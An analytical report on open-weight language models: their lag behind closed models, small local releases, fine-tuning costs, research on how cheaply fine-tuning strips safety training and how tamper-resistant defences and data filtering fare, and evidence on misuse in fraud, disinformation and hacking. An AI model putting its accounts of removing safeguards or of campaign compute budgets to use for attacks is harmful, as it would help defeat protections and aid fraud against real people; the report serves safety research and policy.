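The best open models are too large for a gaming graphics card, but anyone with access to a suitable server can run them. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that they were an average of four months behind the best closed models, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11 points). Its October 2025 estimate, which covered the period since January 2023, was three months and about 7 points.

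For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open model available and found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. This test favors open models, because an open model can count as having caught up while its score is still slightly lower. When Epoch required a higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, trailed closed models in both score and time. It scored 151.6 in April 2026, almost 8 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released three days later. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, in November 2025.

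The lag is longer on tests whose questions developers can't see. A 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks found open models roughly 8 to 10 months behind closed ones on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. It measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each of a series of scores. The difference suggests that open developers tune their models more heavily for public benchmarks than closed developers do, or remove less benchmark material from their training text.

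The private figure may be somewhat too high. Testers often run Chinese models through other companies' servers to keep the questions secret, and faults in these services can lower scores. Some closed developers have also had access to parts of supposedly private tests. But developers may train for the general kinds of task that appear in private benchmarks too, which would make the real-world gap larger. Epoch adds that closed companies do not always release their best models, so its own estimate may understate the gap.

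Later estimates vary with the subject:

| Comparison | Date | Lag, months |
|---|---|---|
| Length of tasks that models can complete | September 2026 | about 4.4 |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

The task-length estimate comes from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described Mozilla's report as partly advocacy, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's general estimate. The other two estimates come from Epoch, which found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open model for cybersecurity.

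Someone with access to a server can therefore use models that are probably four to ten months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. The owner of a gaming card has to wait longer, but the lags were estimated with different methods, so the difference between them is not a reliable measure of the extra delay.

### Three small releases from late 2026

Muse Glimmer, Inkling 2 Mini and MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B are all meant for people's own devices, and all three come under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

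| Model | Release | Parameters, total | Parameters, active | Artificial Analysis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer 30B | August 2026 | 29.6B | 29.6B | 6 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | November 2026 | 26.4B | 3.4B, or 5.4B counting repeated layers | 20 |
| MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B | December 2026 | 15B | 2.77B | 11 |

The scores for Muse Glimmer and MiniCPM5 come from Artificial Analysis in December. Faisal (2026) reported the score of 20 in *Thinking Machines Ships Inkling 2 Mini* in late November, so comparing the scores assumes that Artificial Analysis used the same version of its index both times.

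Older scores are not comparable with those from December because changes to the index lowered scores. Doubleword's *Muse Glimmer 30B* listed the model at 35 after its August release, compared with 6 in December. 智东西's *2B参数！国产“小钢炮”模型开源，打赢12B谷歌Gemma 4* (2026) reported a September score of 23 for the smaller MiniCPM5-2B, about twice what the 15B model scored in December.

Meta made Muse Glimmer by distilling its larger model Muse Spark. The model card does not give the number of training tokens, so outsiders can't calculate how overtrained the model is or how much compute its training took. Meta reports scores of 76.0% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and 94.7% on the 2026 AIME mathematics competition. It also reports that the two 4-bit versions lose 0.2% and 1.0% of the model's accuracy on average across 15 benchmarks. These drops are small given the damage that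 quantization caused in some of the experiments on overtrained models, though Meta measured benchmark accuracy and those experiments measured loss on ordinary text.

Inkling 2 Mini does best on programming. Thinking Machines Lab reports that it solved 48.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, more than any other open model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. The company trained most of the weights directly in a 4-bit format, so users don't have to compress it afterwards. As a demonstration, staff ran the model offline on a MacBook Pro during a flight, and it built a playable flight simulator within minutes.

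The company also tested a research version that can repeat its layers a variable number of times. More repetitions improved its performance on long texts but not on knowledge tests. This supports the view that the number of stored parameters limits how many facts a model can hold. Inkling 2 Mini partly makes up for this limit by searching, and it led open models of similar size on several search benchmarks.

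Repeated layers also make parameter counts harder to interpret. Artificial Analysis ranks MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B first among open models with fewer than 4 billion active parameters, even though Inkling 2 Mini has 3.4 billion and a higher score. The ranking probably uses the 5.4 billion figure for Inkling 2 Mini, which is a better guide to its compute per token. Its total of 26.4 billion parameters determines how much memory it needs.

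MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is unusually good at mathematics for its size. WATTBA reports that it officially took part in the final of the 2026 Chinese Mathematical Olympiad and scored 123 out of 126, enough for a gold medal. In OpenBMB's own test on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, it scored 32 points, three above the gold-medal threshold. A model that fits on a phone can therefore solve very hard mathematical problems, which require little knowledge of obscure facts.

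It scored −2 on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that rewards correct answers and penalises invented ones. Qwen3.8-27B scored −6 despite being almost twice as large. The smaller model does not necessarily know more, because a model can also raise its score by declining to answer when it is unsure.

### Downloads and actual use

Small open models are widely downloaded. OpenBMB's MiniCPM series had passed 50 million downloads by August 2026, according to 智东西. Meta's Hugging Face page for the compressed version of Muse Glimmer listed 136,783 downloads over the previous month, and LM Studio's *muse-glimmer* page showed about 250,500 more by early September. LM Studio is a program for running models on a personal computer, so its figure is better evidence of local use than a count from Hugging Face, where companies also download models for their servers. LM Studio's page lists a minimum of 26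 GB of system memory, so most of these users probably had high-end machines.

Chinese developers made the leading open models in Epoch AI's May 2026 data, including Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1. In October, Hugging Face listed 7.52 million downloads for Qwen3.8-27B, which is also Chinese. These figures don't show how much of actual use is of Chinese models, because a downloaded copy may run once or serve thousands of people, and people who use a model through a hosted service don't download it at all.

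Companies also host all three of the small open models on their servers, so people without suitable hardware can still use them, but only under the provider's controls.

### Running, fine-tuning and training from scratch

More people can run a model than can fine-tune it, and very few can train one from scratch. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives the practical minimum for each kind of work with the 16-bit version of the 30B model:

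| Task | Nvidia H100 chips with 80 GB |
|---|---|
| Running the model | 1 |
| Light fine-tuning (LoRA) | 1 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 8 |
| Reinforcement learning with LoRA | 1, but slow; 8 for a faster setup |
| Reinforcement learning on all the weights | usually more than 8 |

LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. It needs little more memory than running the model, so anyone who can rent one data-centre chip can use it on a 30B model. Storing the original weights at 4 bits reduces memory use further.

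Fine-tuning all the weights takes much more memory because the software also stores an adjustment for each parameter and a record of earlier adjustments. A common setup needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 474 GB for Muse Glimmer. For LFM2.5-350M, the most overtrained model in the first section's table, the same setup needs about 6 GB plus working memory, so a person with a gaming graphics card could fine-tune the whole model.

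Training a model from scratch takes far more compute than fine-tuning it. Epoch AI estimates that Meta used 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Llama 3.1 8B. If an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about 40% of its peak speed, that training would take 95 years on one chip or five weeks on a thousand. Fine-tuning the same model on 10 million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6ND formula, or 20 minutes on one chip.

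Overtraining makes this difference larger, because the developer pays for the extra training and everyone else gets a smaller model to run or fine-tune. Training compute is therefore a poor guide to who can use the finished model. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B runs on a laptop, while the original Kimi K2 needs a server, although Moonshot used only 2.5 times as much compute to train it (3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Epoch AI).

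## Fine-tuning experiments: what it costs to remove safeguards

Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, and researchers have done this for less than 20 cents. Others have looked for safeguards that cost more to remove. The most durable so far keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start, though a recent paper disputes how durable even these are.

### Why refusals are easy to undo

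A model learns most of what it knows during pretraining. Safety training comes later and mainly teaches it when to refuse, without deleting the knowledge or skill behind the refused answer. For example, a model that refuses to write a fraudulent email can still write an ordinary business email, which takes almost the same skills. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted in *Deep Ignorance*, describe the result of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that stay much the same. Removing the wrapper takes few examples because the model does not have to relearn those abilities.

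Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI trained a copy to stop refusing, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). The copy refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused. A version also trained in biology and web browsing scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%, but the extra training accounts for part of that gain.

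### The measured cost

An early study by Qi and colleagues reported the lowest published price: it compromised a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20, through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service (Gomes, *The Open-Weight Paradox*, 2026). *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a study that did a much larger job, undoing the safety training of a 70B Llama 2 model, for under $200 of compute.

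The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) estimates that fine-tuning safeguards designed to resist tampering can be removed with dozens of training examples in "a matter of minutes". Gomes extends this estimate to safeguards in general. Ordinary refusal training should be no harder to remove. The second key update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives a similar figure of fewer than 100 examples for tamper-resistant techniques.

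The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large international group of experts, describes the safeguards of open-weight models as "more easily removed" than those of closed ones, but does not give a price for removing them. It says the main concern is highly motivated people, since many users will lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards. It also lists the real-world effectiveness of technical protections as a major gap in the evidence.

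These prices leave out failed attempts, and a successful run may take several tries. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) allowed for this by trying 40 variations of each kind of tampering on each of 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. A result counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, the test of exam questions that need reasoning. Every model scored above 0.74, and the 7B and 8B models without special defences reached 0.86 to 0.90.

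Without the limit on lost ability, the most harmful-looking version of Qwen3-8B scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%, so its answers would probably have been of little practical use. Two smaller Qwen3 models gave noticeably more harmful answers when the team raised the limit to 20%. That would fit the greater sensitivity of overtrained models, but the team did not design the experiment to test this. The harmfulness scores also measure how convincing an answer is, not whether it would work.

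Most people who want a model without refusals can download one that someone else has already modified. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), a joint document by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, points out that a single modified copy can reach a large number of users. One example is the widely downloaded "Uncensored" version of Qwen3.8-27B.

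### What a smaller model changes

The table shows what it takes to fine-tune on a million tokens for the 8B and 60B models from the section on scaling laws. A million tokens is a generous amount, since a hundred examples usually contain far fewer. The figures use the 6ND formula and the previous section's chip speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

| | 8B model trained on 15T tokens | 60B model trained on 1.2T tokens |
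|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute, FLOP | 7.2 × 10²³ | 4.3 × 10²³ |
| Fine-tuning on 1 million tokens, FLOP | 4.8 × 10¹⁶ | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Time on one chip | 2 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Fine-tuning as a share of pretraining | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 1.2 million |
| Size of the weights at 4 bits | 4.3 GB | 32.4 GB |

Fine-tuning the larger model takes 7.5 times as much compute, but that is still only 15 minutes on one chip. Forty attempts would take ten hours.

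Fine-tuning compute as a share of pretraining compute depends only on the number of tokens used in each stage, because the number of parameters cancels out. Overtraining therefore lowers this share without reducing the compute that fine-tuning needs.

Small size matters mainly because people can alter small models on hardware they own. The 60B model is too big for a gaming card, so altering it probably means renting a chip, which leaves a payment record and involves a company that could refuse the job. The barrier is higher still for the largest open models. Tse and colleagues expect this risk to be concentrated among well-resourced groups, because serving and fine-tuning these models takes substantial compute and expertise.

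Larger models do not have stronger safeguards. In a preliminary test by Hossain and colleagues, a 32B Qwen3 model reached a harmfulness score of 0.86 after tampering, compared with 0.81 for the 8B version, and a 70B Llama 3 model reached 0.93, up from 0.83 for its 8B version. Larger models also usually give their users more dangerous abilities once the safeguards are gone, though small models are easier to alter at home. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap between Safety Trained and Helpful Only LLMs*, from the research group FAR.AI, reports that the difference between a model with safeguards and the same model without them often grows with size.

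### Tamper-resistant training and unlearning

Some developers try to design safety training that makes safeguards harder to remove. A method called TAR simulates tampering during this training and adjusts the model to withstand it. Circuit breaking disrupts the model's internal processing when it encounters harmful material. Unlearning methods try to suppress knowledge of a whole subject, such as dangerous biology, instead of teaching the model to refuse questions about it.

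Hossain and colleagues tested five defended versions of an 8B Llama 3 model, all published by other researchers. Four gave little or no protection against deliberate tampering. The TAR version lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but its MMLU-Pro score before tampering was only about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from failing to follow the required answer format, but most came from wrong answers.

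The team themselves then applied seven defences to three models, with similar results. Two cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores below 10%, yet average harmfulness after tampering stayed at 0.70 or more. None of the defences withstood the full-strength attack, but they did better against a deliberately weakened one that used little training and only a small share of harmful examples. After careful tuning, one of them reduced the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07.

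These results help explain why published defences often look stronger than they are. Hossain's team cites a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of adversarial fine-tuning, while other groups' tests found that the best defences resisted several hundred. A developer who chooses the attacks used to test their own defence can easily miss a more effective one.

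Fine-tuning can also undo unlearning. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, circuit breaking at first suppressed biology knowledge about as well as any other method, but fine-tuning the model on harmless text soon restored it. A model can therefore do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and still hold most of that knowledge in its weights.

### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025 by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, describes an attempt to keep a model from ever learning dangerous biology by removing text about it before pretraining. Software first searched the documents for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from about 24,000 biology papers. Over 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. A small classifier then judged which of the remaining documents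 were really about dangerous biology. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. The strictest version skipped the second stage and dropped every flagged document, which removed about 8% of the main training text. It scored near chance on biology questions where it had to judge each possible answer separately, and the team saw no loss of general ability.

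The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, over ten times as much as the best defences added after pretraining withstood. Each run took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips and used 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the 6ND formula, or 1/1,800 of the pretraining compute. That is over 200 times the compute for the million-token example above, but a small organisation could still afford it.

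The team does not present this as a high barrier in itself. Someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. Good training text may be harder to get, since the biology dataset and its related tests cost over $200,000 to make. Genuinely dangerous material might cost more to assemble, but nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing knowledge in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each one. The filtered models did well because they could still read and reason about biology. Circuit breaking made them worse at using the passages, so the two defences complement each other. But no combination withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. The team notes that a person who can find such a passage with a search tool could also read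 it without the model. The model may still help someone who can't understand the passage alone.

Filtering training data appears to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic or harmful text, the resulting models' refusals were sometimes easier to get around. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, so removing those documents leaves a gap in the model's knowledge, whereas a willingness to help with harmful requests does not depend on any particular document.

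The UK AI Security Institute and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* both describe filtering as about ten times more effective than later defences, but these are not independent confirmations. The institute was describing results from the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, which it helped to run, and the report almost certainly takes its figure from the same study.

The results may also not carry over to heavily overtrained models. The *Deep Ignorance* models were trained on about 80 tokens per parameter, four times the Chinchilla ratio. Training an 8B model on 15 trillion tokens uses 27 times as much text. If a filter misses the same share of dangerous documents, 27 times as many will reach the model, and each missed fact may appear often enough for the model to learn it.

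### Does filtering really make relearning slower?

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues challenged the *Deep Ignorance* result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026). They argue that how quickly a model can learn dangerous information depends on its parameterization, the particular set of numbers, or weights, that represents it, as well as on how much of that information it already contains. Different sets of weights can produce exactly the same answers but respond differently to training.

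One of their proofs uses a model with a single parameter, a. The input X is either −1 or +1, the correct answer is X itself, and the model's output is aX. If a = 0, the output is always 0, so it contains no information about the right answer. The loss is

L(a) = ½(a − 1)²

The slope at a = 0 is −1, so one training step of size 1 moves a from 0 to 1, and the model is then always right. The model learned the task in one step even though it started with no knowledge of it. So no rule based only on the missing information can guarantee that relearning will be slow.

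The team also tested the published *Deep Ignorance* models. They first rewrote each model's weights in a form that left its answers unchanged. This step took little computation and no new data. They then trained the models for 293 steps and measured accuracy on biology questions, including some they had held back from training.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-back questions |
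|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original form | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, original form | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The filtered model originally learned more slowly than the unfiltered one, but rewriting its weights closed the gap on the training questions. The team also made the unfiltered model look resistant by rewriting its weights in the opposite way, even though it had been trained on all the dangerous text. They conclude that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* is "simply" an artifact of how the weights represent the model.

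The held-back questions support a weaker conclusion. A model can memorise the answers to questions it has trained on, so new questions are a better test of whether it has regained knowledge of the subject. On these questions, the faster filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one, compared with 15 points before the change. Each model had only three runs, and their scores varied by several points, so the remaining gap could be due to chance. The training was also much shorter than the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*, so the experiment does not show what would happen over a longer attack.

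Elsewhere in the paper, Rosati and colleagues are more cautious, limiting the finding to these runs and this amount of training and accepting that filtering can still slow an attack. Their stronger point is that an attacker can choose whichever form of the model learns fastest, so a developer who claims resistance has to test that form as well.

The *Deep Ignorance* team does not appear to have published a reply. Its finding that filtered models start with less dangerous knowledge still stands, since the critique concerns only how quickly they can regain it.

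### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

*Deep Ignorance* also tried adding deliberately false biology text to the training data, which did not clearly help. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) had more success with a different addition to filtering. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed the fifth of the training text with the most medical content. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents.

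They then fine-tuned each model on medical articles and counted how many tokens of fine-tuning it needed to match a model trained on unfiltered text at predicting such articles. For comparison, they tested filtering alone and a common unlearning method applied to the filtered model after pretraining.

| Model size | Filtering alone, million tokens | Filtering and later unlearning, million tokens | Filtering and suppression during pretraining, million tokens |
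|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224M | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521M | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, relearning took about 20 times as many tokens after suppression during pretraining as after filtering alone. The later unlearning harmed the model's answers on medical tests more, yet fine-tuning reversed it about 14 times faster. A low score before tampering therefore does not reliably predict how long a safeguard will last. Suppression during pretraining barely affected the model's loss on general text but made the model somewhat worse at biology, which overlaps with medicine.

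The absolute amount of compute is still tiny. Training a 1.03B-parameter model on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or roughly half a minute on the chip assumed earlier. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that every model they tested caught up within the limits of their attack.

Glarou and Jaggi's result for filtering alone was about 0.1 million tokens, compared with 300 million in the earlier *Deep Ignorance* experiment, but the two experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted the tokens needed to reach a certain loss on medical articles, which a model can lower by picking up the articles' style and vocabulary before it learns many facts. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether models could answer questions. The subjects and model sizes also differed, so the figures do not show that filtering is 3,000 times weaker than the *Deep Ignorance* team thought.

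Encouragingly, resistance grew with model size in these experiments, but all the models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Nobody has shown that the trend continues in overtrained models or for genuinely dangerous knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi do not discuss the argument by Rosati's team in their main text, so it is unclear whether rewriting the weights would speed up relearning in their models too.

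### OpenAI's worst-case study

If developers can't rely on safeguards, they can assess how dangerous a model would be without them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include malicious fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI made such an assessment of gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025.

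They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars who could not train such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals and trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They then compared the results with other open models and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" level of risk in both areas. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

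In biology, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on the rest. On tests by the outside organisation SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3, and scored 3 to 5 points higher than the open model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Asking several copies of the model the same question and taking the most common answer did not raise its scores.

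The cybersecurity training achieved even less. The gain on professional-level hacking competitions was within the margin of error, and the model solved none of the simulated networks without hints. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and trouble with tools, which specialised training did not fix. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional-level competition problems.

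These results show that removing refusals is cheap because the model already has the abilities, while adding new abilities is expensive. OpenAI's own experts gained little here from trying to add abilities, beyond the gains from removing refusals and adding web browsing. A model's abilities at release are therefore a reasonable first guide to what a modified version could do, if testers measure them without refusals and with suitable tools.

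The study also gives some evidence on milder filtering. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous biology text out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. It then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data had not been reduced in the same way. Once both models had stopped refusing, they did about equally well on biology. Halving the text on a subject evidently does not make a model as ignorant of it as *Deep Ignorance* did by removing nearly all of it.

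OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the risk from existing open models, which contributed to its decision to publish the weights. The company was judging its own product, although SecureBio ran some of the tests. OpenAI did not give the other open models the same extra training, so it probably underestimated what they could do and so overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But its training data was limited and its tools were simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did.

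The conclusion also applies only to one model at one time. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could raise the risk to a high level even if each added only a little. They thought even small open models might eventually reach OpenAI's "High" level. Open models have improved a lot since then, so a comparison with o3 is weak evidence about whether a release in late 2026 would be safe.

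### Closed models with fine-tuning access

Some closed models share the weakness because their developers let customers fine-tune them. Qi and colleagues showed this with OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, in the experiment that cost less than $0.20. They also compromised Meta's open Llama 2. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists GPT-5 as a more recent closed model that customers can fine-tune. Gomes argues from the earlier results that restricting open weights addresses only one route to the problem and leaves the underlying weakness in place.

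The argument is right about the weakness, but the consequences differ. A company that offers fine-tuning keeps its usual controls over a hosted model and can also check the training examples, although Hossain's team notes that carefully disguised data can get past such checks. Even then, the company can withdraw the altered model after discovering the problem, because the customer never receives the weights.

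*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* describes removing safeguards as far cheaper, and irreversible, when a model's weights are public. The claim about cost is doubtful, since the cheapest example on record used a closed model. Irreversibility is a more important difference between open and closed models than cost.

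## Misuse evidence: capability tests, simulations and reported incidents

Removing a model's refusals matters only if the model can then help someone do harm that would otherwise be harder. Researchers have looked for evidence of this in simulations, experiments on people, tests of hacking and biology, and reports of real crimes. For small models, the evidence is strongest for fraud, deception and sexual deepfakes. The most alarming results on hacking come from open models that are far too large to run on a gaming graphics card.

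### How quickly the required size has fallen

In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) argues in detail that small models are dangerous. Puri, who works at the American research institute RAND, focuses on models with fewer than 30 billion parameters because compression lets them run on cheap hardware.

The first part of the study uses scores for over 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face. Puri averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science, instruction following and several kinds of reasoning. For a series of dates, Puri then took the models that had passed a given average and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. For an average score of 35%, that size shrank about tenfold in a year. The best model on the leaderboard scored 52%.

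A tenfold fall in a year means the required size halves every 3.6 months, close to the densing law's 3.3 to 3.5 months. But both results rely on the kinds of benchmark that developers train for, and Puri accepts that a high score does not guarantee a useful model. Puri's measure also depends on what people upload, so the figure falls if users post many altered copies of one good small model, even though nobody has made a better one.

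### Simulated campaigns

Puri then estimated the computing power needed for four kinds of campaign: fraudulent emails to a company's staff, political disinformation, phone calls in a cloned voice, and sexual deepfakes. Puri based the scale of these campaigns on real cases. The disinformation campaign, for example, was modelled on a network of 13,000 automated accounts that posted roughly 65,000 messages about Brexit in two weeks.

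To estimate the compute each campaign would need, Puri measured how much work typical text, image and audio models did on the V100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip. A program then simulated each campaign many times, varying details such as model size and the length and number of messages. Puri widened the results tenfold in both directions to allow for extra work, such as researching victims, and for more efficient software. One V100 or one Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop computer chip, could supply enough compute for a large part of the range for every campaign. Ten V100s, which Puri says cost only thousands of dollars second-hand, exceeded the highest estimates for all four campaigns.

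Puri's largest version of the disinformation campaign has 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each, or 10 million tokens. At 26.6 tokens per second, the speed that Meta measured for Muse Glimmer 30B on a MacBook, one laptop could generate all the posts in a little over four days.

Computing power is therefore not much of an obstacle, but the campaigns might still fail. Puri assumed that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters would be good enough, and concedes that this is "not totally proven" but expects it to become true soon if it isn't already. The simulation can't test the assumption, because a model uses the same compute to write an unconvincing email as a convincing one.

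Criminals also need accounts to send or post the text from. The email simulation assumes that the attacker already controls corporate email accounts, and a disinformation campaign needs thousands of accounts that the platform has not blocked. The original email fraud and the Brexit network both predate ChatGPT. A small model could reduce the labour in such campaigns, but the simulation doesn't show how much harm that would add.

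### Comparison with ordinary computing work

Puri argues that governments could not restrict access to compute enough to prevent these campaigns without disrupting legitimate work, and reports that each of five ordinary business and research jobs needs more compute than any of the campaigns.

The published figures don't fully support that finding. The table's ranges for the five jobs are Puri's. The two campaign ranges come from applying the 2N FLOP per token formula to Puri's assumptions, before the tenfold margins.

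| Work | Compute, FLOP |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a 20-seat call centre's calls for 8 hours | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Screening emails for fraud at a 1,000-person organisation for 8 hours | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |
| **Fraudulent email campaign** | 10¹⁵ to 7.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| **Disinformation campaign** | 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Recognising objects during 4 hours of self-driving | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
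| Training a recommendation system once | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ |

Only the recommendation system clearly needs more compute than both campaigns, and the call centre needs less than either. The email-screening figure also contains an arithmetic error. A thousand employees who each receive 100 emails of 100 tokens get 10 million tokens, but Puri used 800,000. Correcting this raises the estimate to about 10¹⁶ FLOP, still within the range of the campaigns.

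A weaker form of Puri's policy conclusion still holds. The campaigns and ordinary work overlap so much in the compute they use that no compute limit could stop the campaigns without also restricting ordinary work.

### Experiments on people

Some experiments test whether small models are good enough to deceive or persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), whom Puri cites, found that open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were as politically persuasive as many larger ones and more persuasive than a human control group. This is the best support for Puri's assumption, but the study tested single messages. A real campaign has to reach people who are not paying attention and also hear from the other side.

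People are also bad at recognising synthetic faces and voices. In two other studies that Puri cites, participants identified them correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The image model had fewer than 1 billion parameters, and some of the audio models had fewer than 10 million. These are specialised generators, so their abilities do not come from the overtraining of language models.

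The evidence on fraudulent emails is less direct. Researchers found that Claude 3.5, a closed model from Anthropic, wrote emails as persuasive as those of human experts. Puri points out that several open models with fewer than 32 billion parameters have since overtaken it on Chatbot Arena, later renamed LM Arena. But users there mostly vote on ordinary conversations, so the rankings are weak evidence of how well a model deceives people.

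### Government tests of hacking ability

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested the hacking abilities of leading open models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, used 70 short tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

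On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and on the network it matched models released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a different index for the later GLM-5.3, so the two estimates don't show whether the gap has changed since GLM-5.2.

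The open models were also cheaper to run than the closed models they were compared with. At list prices, an attempt on the network that used 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $85 with the closed models.

The two institutes then jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer open model from Moonshot, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, and the best American models averaged 28.5. On a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome in 41 tasks, while the leading models achieved it in an average of 20.

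The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones because it had no active defenders and its designers had deliberately left a way in. Breaking into harder networks still seems to require the newest closed models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a better protected network with no deliberate way in. Two OpenAI models, without their usual cyber safeguards, broke into it in every completed run, but the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

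These tests are weak evidence of what someone can do with a laptop. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists GLM-5.2 at 744 billion parameters and Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion. At 4 bits per parameter, their weights would take about 400 GB and 1.5 TB, far more than a gaming card can hold, so most criminals would have to rent servers to run them.

### What smaller models can do

Evidence on smaller models is thinner. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) found that small models running on local hardware could complete more complex security exercises when researchers gave them better prompts and instructions. Such exercises have a planted flaw and a known solution, so completing them shows some relevant skill but not an ability to attack a defended organisation.

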